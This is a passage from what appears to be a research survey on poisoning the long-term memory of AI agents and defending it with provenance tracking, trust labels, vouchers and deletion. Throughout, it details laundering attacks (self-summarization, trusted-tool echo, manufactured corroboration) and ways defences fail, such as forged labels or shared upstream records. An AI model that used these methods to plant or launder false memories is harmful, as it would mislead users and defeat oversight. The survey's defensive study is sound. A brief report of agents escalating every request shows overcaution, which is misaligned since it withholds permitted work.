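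The results for the separate parts show that the improvement didn't come from counting each source once.

| Parts of the method in use (DeepSeek) | Correct answers | Answers that repeat the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| One note per family | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Leave out families that a correction has replaced | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Both of these | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Both, and give the model the correction | 91.2% | 3.1% |
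| Full method, with a final check of the answer | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Keeping one note per family lowered accuracy by 17 points and barely reduced the use of old claims. If the remaining note is the wrong one, the model can still follow it, and the removed notes may have held useful context. Almost all the improvement came from giving the model the correction, which in this benchmark is the correct answer. The final check can replace the model's answer with a short passage from the correction.

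(The starting figure of 82.5% is also milder than the problem it represents. It matches the average of the 98% for histories without new notes and the roughly 67% for histories with them.)

The method can lower accuracy when the model isn't repeating old answers. On travel-planning tasks, where the model never repeated one, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 69.0%, apparently because the method withheld useful notes. On shopping and medical questions, where old answers were common, the method raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

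### Estimating the number of sources

*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes CAMA, a system for groups of agents that share a memory. CAMA estimates how far each note draws on each of up to six underlying pieces of evidence, rather than sorting notes into fixed families. The estimate depends on the question, so two notes from one document might count as the same evidence about an account number but as separate evidence about delivery times.

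CAMA then scores how strongly each piece of evidence is present, using only the note that represents it best, so additional copies don't raise the score. If *p* is each piece's share of the total, the effective number of sources is:

1 / (sum of *p*²)

Suppose the invoice agent retrieves ten notes about the supplier. Nine trace back to the fraudster's page and list account 4471, while one comes from the supplier's contract and lists a different account. A majority vote would choose 4471 by nine to one. If CAMA groups the notes correctly, each account has one piece of evidence and a share of one half, so the effective number of sources is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 2.

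A tie doesn't settle which account is right, so CAMA also estimates how reliable each piece of evidence is. It can also look for more evidence by searching again with a different query or following a recorded link from a note to the note it came from. The reliability estimate depends partly on how often the agent that wrote a note has been right before, so CAMA could have the same weakness as SuperLocalMemory and rate the nine bad notes as reliable because of the invoice agent's good record.

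Lin and colleagues tested cases in which copies of a wrong answer outnumbered independent notes with the right one. On one benchmark, majority voting found the right answer in 33.5% of these cases, the best existing method in 60.7%, and CAMA in 71.2%. CAMA made about four model calls per question, while simply giving the model the retrieved notes took one, but CAMA used only slightly more text than majority voting.

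The test cases suited the method fairly well. The researchers made the copies by paraphrasing and summarizing existing notes, and they recorded each copy's exact source. CAMA had also learned from similar examples. An attacker's copies would have no such record and might look less alike.

### When the record of ancestry is missing or wrong

These methods need different amounts of information about where reports came from. Grouping papers by trial worked for GPT-5.5 when every paper carried the right label. Li and colleagues' method needs a family label for every note and information about which correction to trust. CAMA can run without any records of ancestry, but its success rate on the same benchmark fell from 71.2% to 63.4% when Lin and colleagues removed the hints it gets from recorded links. It still beat the best existing method, so the text of the notes evidently contained useful clues.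 But the same text can come from copying or from separate reporting, and an attacker can choose text that gives fewer clues.

Some errors in the family labels made little difference in Li and colleagues' tests. The method gained about three points with noisy labels and about two and a half with correct ones. This is a weak test of the labels, because even correct ones had contributed so little. A missing or unreliable correction mattered far more. In that case, accuracy was 37.8% without the method and 21.2% with it, because the method withheld old notes without a good replacement.

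Random errors also do less harm than errors that favour one side. The invoice agent's note may be labelled "written by our agent" and the database entry "company record". Nobody falsified either label, but a system that trusted them would put the two records in different families and show the model one from each, so account 4471 would appear to have two independent sources.

A wrong link can also hide independent evidence. Suppose someone at the company phones the supplier's finance office, learns that account 4471 is false, and saves a note of the call. If the memory system records that note as an update of the agent's old note, both will belong to the family that began with the fraudster's page. A system that keeps one note per family might then keep the old note and drop the new one.

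## Can trust be tied to origin so that confirmation cannot be faked?

The label "written by our agent" on the invoice note was accurate, but it showed who last wrote down the account number instead of the web page the number came from. Origin binding is meant to prevent this. When the agent writes a memory, the channel the content arrived on determines what the memory may be used for, and later rewriting cannot expand those uses.

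Taint tracking extends the rule to everything made from an item. If an untrusted page goes into a summary, the summary is untrusted too, and so is anything the agent later writes from it. Louck traces both ideas to computer security work in the 1970s, including Biba's principle that low-integrity inputs may not raise an item's trust. Neither requires judging whether a text looks malicious.

### How TMA-NM sets and raises authority

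Louck's system is called TMA-NM, short for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". A monitor program outside the language model labels each item by its channel when the item is written to memory.

| Channel | What the memory may do |
|---|---|
| The user's own messages | License an action |
| A trusted, authenticated tool | License an action |
| The agent's own notes | Inform an answer |
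| Web pages, documents and other outside content | Neither, though the agent may still mention it with its source |

A note gets the agent's label only if nothing untrusted went into it. Otherwise it inherits the lowest label among its sources. The monitor can't inspect what happens inside a tool, so it labels the output based on the tool and its inputs. The output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every argument and retrieved memory in the call was trusted.

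Authority can rise in two ways. At least two independent trusted parties, such as an internal registry and a bank's confirmation service, can vouch for the same value, or the user can approve the specific action. That approval is a single-use token tied to the tool, the value (here the account number), the amount and the time, so nobody can reuse it for a second payment or switch it to another account.

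The monitor also records every write, rise in authority and decision in a hash chain. Each entry contains a digest of the one before it, so editing an entry later breaks the chain. This protects the history of decisions, but it can't show that a label was correct when it was assigned.

When the agent proposes a consequential action, such as a payment, the monitor applies this rule:

1. Identify the value that matters for security, such as the account to be paid.
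2. Look for retrieved untrusted memories that push that value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted parties that vouch for the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. Check for a fresh user approval of this exact action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

### Paying the invoice

The fraudster's page arrives through a web tool, so it is labeled as having no authority, and the agent's note about it inherits that label. A month later the agent retrieves the note and proposes a payment to account 4471. The monitor finds that the account number came from an untrusted memory, with no trusted party vouching for it and no approval. It blocks the automatic payment and asks the user instead.

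Ten directory listings of the account wouldn't change the result. The words "Bank-confirmed" on the web page wouldn't either, because they arrive on the same untrusted channel as the number. A run of successfully matched invoices wouldn't help, since the rule doesn't depend on past successes. But if an employee phones the supplier's finance office and then approves the payment, it goes through.

The supplier database is a harder case. In the original story, the agent copied 4471 into the bank-details field. TMA-NM should block that copy if the company classifies a change to bank details as a consequential action. But suppose an employee instead found the same web page and typed the number into the database. When the agent looks up the supplier by name, a trusted tool with a trusted input returns 4471, so the monitor labels the answer as trusted.

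The agent is safer if it also retrieves its old note about the fraudster's page. The monitor then detects that an untrusted memory supports the number and counts the database as only one confirmation, which isn't enough to allow the payment. Without the note, the monitor detects nothing untrusted and allows the payment immediately.

Louck says that requiring two parties limits the damage from any single compromised channel. This is true when the value comes from an untrusted memory and the compromised channel vouches for it. But when the compromised channel supplies the value itself, the published rule allows the action without counting how many parties vouch for the value.

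People can also launder a value unintentionally. TMA-NM doesn't guard ordinary answers, a limit Louck acknowledges, so the agent could tell an employee that a web page lists account 4471. If the employee then types that number into a payment request, it arrives on the user's channel with full authority.

### Three theorems about a small model

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can transform a memory so that its authority rises without a trusted party's consent. The transformations are the three laundering channels: self-summarization, trusted-tool echo and manufactured corroboration. A defence is secure if an untrusted memory can cause a consequential action only after enough independent trusted parties, or a fresh user approval, have raised its authority.

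- **T1:** A defence that decides from a memory's content, or from a record of ancestry that rewriting can change, is malleable and can violate the condition.
- **T2:** If the system doesn't bind origin at the time of writing, it can violate the condition.
- **T3:** A defence that binds authority to origin, and raises it only in the two permitted ways, never violates the condition.

A program called a model checker tested these claims by visiting every state that a simplified version of the system could reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two vouchers. For T1, the checker found a three-step violation: writing an untrusted item, paraphrasing it and acting on it. For T3, the condition held in all 3,270 reachable states.

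Louck also argues that the result should hold for larger systems. The checker confirmed that no single step leads from a safe state of the small model to an unsafe one, and Louck gives a written argument, which isn't machine-checked, for why the number of slots and sessions shouldn't matter.

T3 is close to true by definition, which is probably a bigger limitation than the model's small size. In the model, the condition for taking an action is the same as the security condition, so an action that violates it can't happen. The proof is still useful for ruling out indirect routes, such as a paraphrase that changes a label, but it can't show that the labels are correct.

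Louck explicitly assumes, in A1, that the monitor labels each item by its true channel and that the channel is authentic. The theorems also assume that the system knows which parties are independent.

### Where the 0% comes from

Louck compared five kinds of defence on eight models, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now well behind the frontier. In the table, "session tracking" means following untrusted data within one session but assuming that stored memory is clean.

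| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed | Uncorroborated legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Session tracking | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

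These figures are weaker evidence about the defences than they seem, because each defence in this test is a fixed rule and the language model mainly determines how often there is a harmful action to block. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 74% of self-summarization cases, 68% of tool-echo cases and 61% of manufactured-corroboration cases, an average of 68%. Content scoring has the same average because its rule blocked none of these attacks. Lineage tracking blocked all the manufactured-corroboration attacks but none of the others, so its average is (74 + 68 + 0) / 3, or 47%.

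TMA-NM refuses any untrusted value that lacks vouchers or an approval. In the benchmark, it had the correct labels and the attacker had no genuine vouchers, so the attack success rate had to be 0%. Louck agrees that this result is structural. The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2% for each laundering channel, based on 192 trials with no successes. That interval covers only chance variation between trials, not the main danger, which is a wrong label.

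The comparison with lineage tracking also favours TMA-NM because it assumes that summarizing a page destroys the link between the page and the summary but leaves TMA-NM's origin label in place. A lineage system that linked each summary to everything in the agent's context would keep the link. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about session tracking. Louck's version treats retrieved memory as trusted, so its failures don't show that every session-tracking system would fail.

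The evidence against content scoring is stronger because one test used a real judge, a language model that scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. Louck varied the blocking threshold. At the best threshold that allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded. A much stricter threshold reduced this to 3.7% but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. The test had just 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions, but no threshold came close to separating them.

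The ablation shows what each part of TMA-NM does by removing one at a time. It used a different set of attacks, with triggers that were blatant, disguised or written by an attacker who knew the defence.

| Version | Blatant | Disguised | Attacker knows the defence | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Without origin binding | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Without a way to raise authority | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
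| Without the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Origin binding provides all the protection, because when it is removed, attacks succeed as often as they do with no defence. Vouchers and approvals make outside information usable, and removing them lowers task success by 19 percentage points.

Louck also varied both the number of vouchers required and the number available from one to four. The system allowed legitimate actions whenever enough vouchers were available and blocked them otherwise. None of the 18 attacks succeeded. This confirms that the program counts vouchers correctly, but it doesn't show how often a company would have two, which Louck leaves to future work. For example, a small supplier may be the only party that really knows its bank details.

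Two more realistic tests are better evidence that the design can work in practice. With memories stored in Mem0, which rewrites what it saves, attacks succeeded in 50% of cases without TMA-NM and 0% with it. The monitor kept the labels in its own records, so Mem0's rewriting couldn't remove them. The monitor also allowed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions as the undefended system. In multi-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 61.7% to 0%.

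Tracing a value through the model's reasoning is still a problem. One of Louck's supporting studies matched text to decide which memory a value came from, and an attacker could evade this by disguising the value. The agent might also assemble an account number from fragments on several pages, so no single memory would contain it.

### Who decides that two parties are independent?

Louck counts two parties as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream source of data. The monitor can check identities and compare the domains in its records. But the paper describes no way for the monitor to detect a shared upstream source, so someone has to supply that information.

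Louck tested an attack in which the attacker controls trusted parties and makes them vouch for a false value. The "simple monitor" counts every party separately, while TMA-NM counts parties in the same domain as one.

| Parties the attacker controls | Vouchers required | Simple monitor | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two, in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two, in different domains | 2 | 67% | 67% |
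| Two, in different domains | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The monitor stopped the same-domain pair because its records listed them as sharing a domain. This shows that the system can use correct information about a connection, but not that it can find the connection itself.

Suppose two registries, run by different companies, both import bank details from one upstream record. They have different identities and domains, so the monitor would count two vouchers. The fraudster would need to change only the upstream record.

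If a false account has a 2% chance of getting into any one record, two independent registries would both be wrong 0.04% of the time, while two that copy the same record would both be wrong 2% of the time, or 50 times as often. Requiring confirmation from a third registry wouldn't help if that registry also copied the record.

The forged documents about uranium from Niger misled analysts in the same way, even though the services that relied on them were separate organizations.

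Louck acknowledges that supposedly separate parties may share a dependency, and suggests mapping dependencies and having the parties attest to their independence. Until someone does this, TMA-NM prevents manufactured corroboration only from sources already marked as untrusted. This is still an improvement, because a hundred fraudulent web pages can no longer prevail by number alone. But the company has to decide in advance which parties are independent, and a mistake could affect every payment that relies on them.

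### Asking a person instead of counting vouchers

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by not counting how many sources vouch for a claim. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall ranks memories, from least to most trusted, as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed or system. A claim gets the rank of its least trusted source, and the firewall compares that rank with the risk of the action.

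| Action | Minimum rank required |
|---|---|
| Searching or reading | External |
| Navigating, such as opening a saved workflow | User history |
| Sending, posting or deleting | User-confirmed |
| Paying | User-confirmed |
| Changing a password or other secret | User-confirmed |

The invoice agent's note is external, so the agent can use it to look things up but not to pay. An answer from the supplier database ranks as a trusted tool at best, which is also too low for a payment. The firewall would therefore ask for confirmation in a case where TMA-NM might pay immediately. Agreement between two registries wouldn't raise the rank, though it could mislead the person who has to confirm the payment.

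The firewall must also identify which memory supports an action. It uses the memory's identifier if the agent gives one, and otherwise matches details such as account numbers and web addresses. If several memories match, it uses the least trusted one. This stops the agent from using a confirmed memory about something else to justify the action.

In a test based on recorded agent tasks, the firewall blocked all 629 malicious actions and allowed all 97 legitimate ones. As with TMA-NM, the set-up largely guarantees this, because only the legitimate actions came with a recorded confirmation. The results are more informative when the labels are incomplete or false.

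| Problem with the labels | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of source labels missing | 0% | 88.7% |
| 20% of source labels missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of actions wrongly labelled as read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

The firewall becomes less useful when labels are missing and less safe when they are forged. The attack success rate roughly matches the share of forged labels, as expected for a firewall that does not verify its labels. Xu and colleagues exclude forged labels from their guarantee, along with cases where an attacker tricks a real user into confirming.

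PerMIT is stricter still, because Jiang and colleagues treat the output of every tool as untrusted, including a company's own database. The main agent sees only a placeholder for untrusted content until a person or a checking model approves the exact value. A contaminated database therefore can't authorize a payment without that approval. They also have machine-checked proofs of the core system for runs of any length, which Louck lacks. But they stress that "trusted" refers to a value's source and authorization, not whether it is correct.

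An approval in PerMIT lasts longer than one in TMA-NM. A PerMIT approval covers an exact value and a named tool, whatever the purpose or amount. If someone mistakenly approved account 4471 for the payment tool, the agent could keep paying that account, whereas Louck's TMA-NM token would allow only one payment.

PerMIT also lets users share approvals, so once enough users or agents approve an entry, others can use it without checking it themselves. In one calculation, raising the required number of approvals from 3 to 14 reduced the upper limit on the risk of accepting a poisoned entry by a factor of 58. But in simulations, the risk rose when reviewers were less independent and tended to make the same mistakes, so Jiang and colleagues recommend reviewers from diverse models and users.

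Their live test didn't follow this advice, since each community of up to 90 agents ran on one family of models. None of the 12 malicious entries the researchers submitted became community-approved, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The entries were also direct injections, which would be much easier for reviewers to notice than a plain but false account number.

### Tracing a memory's ancestors

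*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) keeps a signed record of every memory and links each memory to those that were in the agent's context when it was written. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the older memory influenced the new one. If any link above a chosen threshold leads to an untrusted memory, the new memory is untrusted too. The agent can still use such a memory to answer questions, but the system refuses sensitive actions that depend on it.

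Signatures alone are not enough. The invoice agent did write its note, so its signature would be valid. In a scripted test of three attacks, signatures stopped the one in which an unregistered writer planted the memory, but not the two in which the agent itself saved the harmful content. With links added, the system stopped all three.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites if every link in the chain has a weight above the threshold. The guarantee therefore depends on how the weights are set. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything in the context. This would keep the invoice note untrusted however often the agent rewrote it, so self-summarization wouldn't launder it. But it would also mark a legitimate note as untrusted if an unrelated web page was open when the agent wrote it. TMA-NM has the same problem unless its monitor can trace each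 part of a note to its source.

In a more selective method, a language model judges how much each older memory influenced the new one. Suppose it gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link then weighs 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. If a link must weigh at least 0.3 to pass on the untrusted label, the label survives four rewrites and disappears on the fifth.

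MemLineage labels the memory "trusted" by default when no link is above the threshold, so the fraudster's account number would gain full authority just because the judge failed to link it to its origin. In Ouyang and Hou's own tests, attacks succeeded when the agent failed to record a parent, when trusted material reduced an untrusted parent's weight to 0.2, and when a chain was five steps long.

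A strict mode stopped all three attacks. It refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent, counts any link to an untrusted memory, and lowers the threshold for long chains. But a direct reminder from the user also has no parent, so the strict mode blocks that too unless the user confirms it again.

Louck tested a similar change, in which lineage tracking blocks actions when a memory's ancestry is unclear. This reduced the success rate of self-summarization attacks from 78% to 0%, but tool-echo attacks still succeeded 74% of the time because the false value arrived through a trusted tool. The change also blocked every legitimate action with unclear ancestry.

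### Taking the lower of two trust scores

The systems above mostly decide whether a memory may license an action. A different approach is to let untrusted reports influence what the agent believes, but only a little. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a supplier's account number, and updates it with each new report. Every report has a trust score:

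trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

The content score depends on how confident the wording is. A false report that began with "Confirmed" and ended with "verified" scored 0.96, while hedged wording scored 0.25. Singh wrote the false reports and built the scorer, so this shows only that an attacker could game such a score. Taking the minimum means confident wording can't raise a report's trust score above its source's.

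In a simulation, a memory that held four trusted reports of the correct value never adopted a false one, even when an attacker then added up to 50 false reports through a source with a trust score of 0.2. When the memory instead adopted whichever value had the most reports, ten false reports were enough for the attack to succeed every time. The invoice agent would be more vulnerable than the simulated memory because it starts with no trusted reports of the supplier's account.

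The protection also disappeared when the false reports passed through a trusted tool, because the memory gave them the tool's high score. Attack success returned to 100%. It fell back to 0% when Singh gave the reports the low score of their original source. But Singh assigned that score directly and didn't build the taint tracking that a real system would need to determine it.

The formula helps explain both the protection and its drawback. If there are two possible accounts, it treats a report with a trust score of 0.2 as having a 20% chance of naming the right one and an 80% chance of naming the wrong one. Each such report therefore divides the odds of the account it names by four. A score of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, which fits Singh's finding that the defence holds up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

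This treats an unknown source as one that is usually wrong, like giving a source NATO's grade for unreliable when the evaluator has no basis for judging it. A fraudster might exploit this by publishing the supplier's genuine account number on untrusted pages. Four trusted reports, each scored 0.9, would favor the genuine account over a single rival by 6,561 to 1. By Singh's formula, seven untrusted reports naming the genuine account would be enough to make the rival look more likely. Singh didn't test this attack.

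Singh tested honest corrections from a source with a trust score of 0.3. Accuracy fell from 100% without the cap to 54% with it, and to 21% in the cases with the most conflicting reports. If the supplier really changed banks and announced it on a website that the agent didn't trust, the announcement would make the agent more confident in the old account.

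## What does distrust cost, and can a bad memory be withdrawn?

Distrust can keep out honest corrections as well as lies, as it did in Singh's tests. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the same trade-off in Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company.

### Ranking memories by trust

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is buried in a long chat history. For each question, a language model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges stating it. In one set, a user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the real number was 20. These 360 fake memories made up only 1.2% of the store, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

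Aegis screens everything before storing it. In another test, its screen caught 83.2% of hidden instructions but none of the 360 fake memories. A wrong number in a sentence about playlists, for example, can't be spotted without knowing the right one.

The second defence is in the search step, where Aegis ranks memories partly by how far it trusts the channel they came from. Leaving out some minor terms, the formula is:

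score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust)

The user's conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and untrusted content has 0. With the default trust weight of 0.15, a trusted memory starts with a lead of 0.15 × 0.7, or 0.105. The similarity weight is 0.60, so an untrusted memory cancels that lead if its similarity is 0.105 / 0.60, or 0.175, higher. The fake memories reused the wording of the questions, which made their similarity 0.32 higher than that of the real evidence. Accuracy with this defence was 31.7%, statistically no different from accuracy without it.

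Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. An untrusted memory now needed a similarity advantage of 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But honest memories rarely match a question that much better than everything else in the store. In a store with no fake memories, where the real evidence was labeled untrusted, the search returned none of that evidence for any of the 120 questions. The trust ranking reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%, though the model abstained instead of guessing in 96.2% of its responses.

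The larger weight suppressed real evidence more than it suppressed fake memories. In the poisoned store, fake memories still made up 8.8% of the search results because their wording closely matched the questions, while no real evidence with the same label appeared.

Results were much better in a store where about 94% of the untrusted content was harmless, with the larger weight raising accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70%. However, none of the harmless content contained an answer, so no answers were lost by excluding it. Karunanidhi estimates that a system in which 10% of the needed evidence is untrusted would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

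Karunanidhi argues that no trust weight would work well, because the similarity an attacker can gain is about as large as the ordinary differences between memories. That seems plausible, but the experiment covered only two weights and one memory system.

### Reserving places in the search results

Karunanidhi suggests reserving places instead of adjusting scores. For example, a system that retrieves 15 memories could keep two places for untrusted ones. An attacker couldn't get a third untrusted memory retrieved by wording it better, and useful outside evidence could still be retrieved. Karunanidhi didn't build or test this.

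The existing results suggest that reserved places wouldn't be enough on their own. In the undefended store, fake memories took 20% of the results, or three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have changed nothing. The attack also worked without pushing out the real evidence. In the store with mostly harmless untrusted content, an undefended search still found the real evidence for 99.2% of questions, but the model answered only 31.7% correctly. A lower limit might help, though the attacker's text would probably take the reserved places as well. The model would also need to see which results are untrusted and give them less weight.

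### How often the user has to answer a question

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested whether models act on such labels. Six models each played an office assistant in a simulation of 60 sessions, handling payment accounts and contact addresses for 20 invented companies. The user stated 20 of these details, and another 15 genuine ones arrived only in outside documents. An attacker planted 30 more items in other documents. Motwani ran five versions of the simulation for each model.

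In one condition, the models could see a label on each memory but nothing enforced it. In the enforced condition, the system blocked any action based on an untrusted memory unless the user confirmed the value, and it never merged trusted and untrusted notes. Motwani measured the drawbacks of distrust in separate runs with no attacker.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Labels only | Enforced | Requests completed correctly without the user: no defence | Labels only | Enforced |
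|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four of the models, but Llama and Terra often acted on an untrusted memory when they had nothing better. In all 990 cases where a model was given both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it used the trusted one. This is encouraging for Karunanidhi's proposal as long as the store contains a trusted answer, but the invoice agent has none for its supplier's account.

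The figure of 86% for every model follows from the design of the test. The user had to answer one question about each of the 15 outside details, the first time an action depended on it, so 15 of the 105 requests, or 14%, prompted a question. The system then stored the answer as the user's own statement and didn't have to ask again. The number of questions therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, not on how often it uses them. A company whose agent learned 1,000 suppliers' bank accounts from outside documents would have to answer about 1,000 questions, plus another whenever a supplier changed banks.

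Labels without enforcement made the cautious models ask more questions. The system merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same topic and gave the result the untrusted label, so the models asked again. Of Gemini's 155 questions, 80 were about something the user had already answered. Blanket distrust is worse, since the agents Kwon told to distrust their memory escalated every request.

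When a detail was missing, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Claude Haiku asked the user for it. Llama tried to act anyway, so the system interrupted with a confirmation prompt in about 10% of requests. A prompt that shows the value and its source is quick to answer but easy to approve without thinking. When the simulated user approved half of the bad prompts, the attack success rate was 15.3% for Llama and 4% for Terra.

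Asking the user an open-ended question avoids careless approval, but Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer. A real employee might copy a wrong answer from the fraudster's page.

The planted texts were simple templates that didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. Distrust had another drawback in the test, because untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions. Under enforcement, between 1% and 7% of requests needed a detail that had expired or that the model had never saved.

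### Why deleting the note isn't enough

Suppose the company learns that the supplier page was fraudulent and deletes the agent's note about it. By then the agent may have copied account 4471 into the supplier database, included it in a monthly summary and saved a payment procedure that uses it. Deleting the note doesn't remove the account number from any of these. The DIA made the same mistake when it warned that a defector was a fabricator but didn't recall his report.

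Current memory systems do little to prevent this. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced source items in six of these systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent afterwards. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes SkillJack, an attack that works through the skills an agent learns from poisoned records. Deleting the original records failed to stop the attack in 80% of cases.

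Deletion works much better when the poison hasn't spread. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the planted item and searching again restored normal behaviour in more than 90% of the cases where that item had misled the model, though the researchers already knew which item to delete.

A bad memory can also raise trust in things that contain none of its text. Suppose a business directory agrees with the company's database on nine out of ten accounts, so the agent rates the directory 90% reliable. If three of those matches were false accounts from fraudulent pages, the rating should fall to 60%, and the agent should reconsider everything else it accepted because the directory listed it. Searching the memory for "4471" wouldn't find those entries.

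### Finding the memory responsible

Before anyone can withdraw a memory, they have to realise that memory is the problem. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted documents in a store shared by three agents that wrote business reports. The documents looked like compliance policies and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the reports should have left out.

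The researchers then used three existing methods to diagnose 64 of these failures from the agents' logs. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed half to the model and half to memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's headline claim that attribution always blamed the model therefore applies to only one method, though none was reliable. A company that believed the model was at fault might retrain it, leave the document in place and see the same violation again.

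Ahad and colleagues propose a removal test instead. It runs the task several times to confirm that the harm recurs, then removes one stored document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and runs the task again after each removal. The first removal that stops the harm identifies the document responsible.

The test found the planted document in 21 of the 24 scenarios where the harm recurred (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. In the three scenarios it missed, one model kept including patient identifiers even without the document, apparently because clinical vocabulary had built up in memory. The scenarios used only eight planted documents, so the success rate is fairly uncertain.

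Like other removal tests, this one can miss an item that has a copy elsewhere. Testing every combination of items would solve this, but 20 items have more than a million combinations.

### Removing the bad and keeping the good

Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their own poisoned memories, using a neutral prompt that didn't identify the harmful content. On average, the agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, preserved all the memories the user needed in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In about three cases out of ten, they removed the harmful content but also lost at least one memory the user needed. Measuring removal alone would miss this loss, because an agent that deleted its entire memory would score 100%.

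The results varied widely between set-ups. With the memory system A-MEM, the agent OpenClaw running on GPT-5.5 repaired 93.3% of cases, while Hermes running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 21.2%. Each case ran only once per set-up, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A record of sources makes bad memories easier to remove. In *memorywire*'s recovery test, deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest of seven procedures, with 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that combined removing the poison, keeping useful memories and preventing the poison's return. Detectors that inspected the content scored 0.036.

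Motwani also withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without source labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the models had saved stayed in memory, because the notes didn't show where they came from. With labels, none stayed. But each label covered everything the agent wrote after reading an outside document in that session, so the withdrawal would also have removed genuine notes, though Motwani didn't measure how many.

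### What the record has to contain

Programs that keep reasons for their beliefs, so that they can revise them later, date back to the "truth maintenance" research of the 1970s. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) connects that work to agent memory and stresses that the record must include every actual dependency. To find and re-score everything that descends from a bad source, a system would need to record:

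- the original source of each item, including its address, channel and date;
- every item that was in the agent's context when it wrote a new one, including during merges and edits;
- the evidence for each separate claim in a note;
- every change to a trust score or to an item's authority, and the event that caused it;
- every action and outside copy, such as a payment or database entry, and the memories behind it.

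In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) studied deletion for privacy, where a user asks an agent to forget something. They planted secrets such as door codes in conversations and had a language model write memories from them. When they erased only the message that contained a secret, an attacker with full access to the storage could still recover 67 of 71 secrets from the memories. When they also erased every memory the model had written from input that included the message, directly or through another memory, the attacker recovered none.

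This rule also erases many memories that have nothing to do with the secret. If someone withdraws a random share *p* of messages, a memory that draws on *f* messages survives with a probability of about:

(1 − p)^f

A summary that draws on 130 messages has a 0.99¹³⁰, or 27%, chance of surviving the withdrawal of 1% of messages. In the experiment, withdrawing 1% erased 73% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time. The shorter windows also led to better answers. Recording only the few sources that seem most relevant would save more memories, but could miss the one a detail came from.

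*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) treats a memory's link to a bad source as a reason to review the memory, because the link doesn't prove the memory wrong. *Stashbird* (2026) lists the conversations that support each stored relationship and deletes the relationship only when that list is empty. This method could still fail if the supporting items depend on each other. For example, the agent's note and the database entry would each appear to support the other after the fraudster's page was gone. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) therefore excludes circular support and any evidence derived from the withdrawn item.

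The evidence also has to support the particular claim. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that keeps a derived memory if it has at least one trusted source that the fault didn't affect. Suppose a supplier summary draws on both the fraudulent page and a real invoice. The invoice supports only the tip about the reference field, but the method could keep the whole summary, including account 4471.

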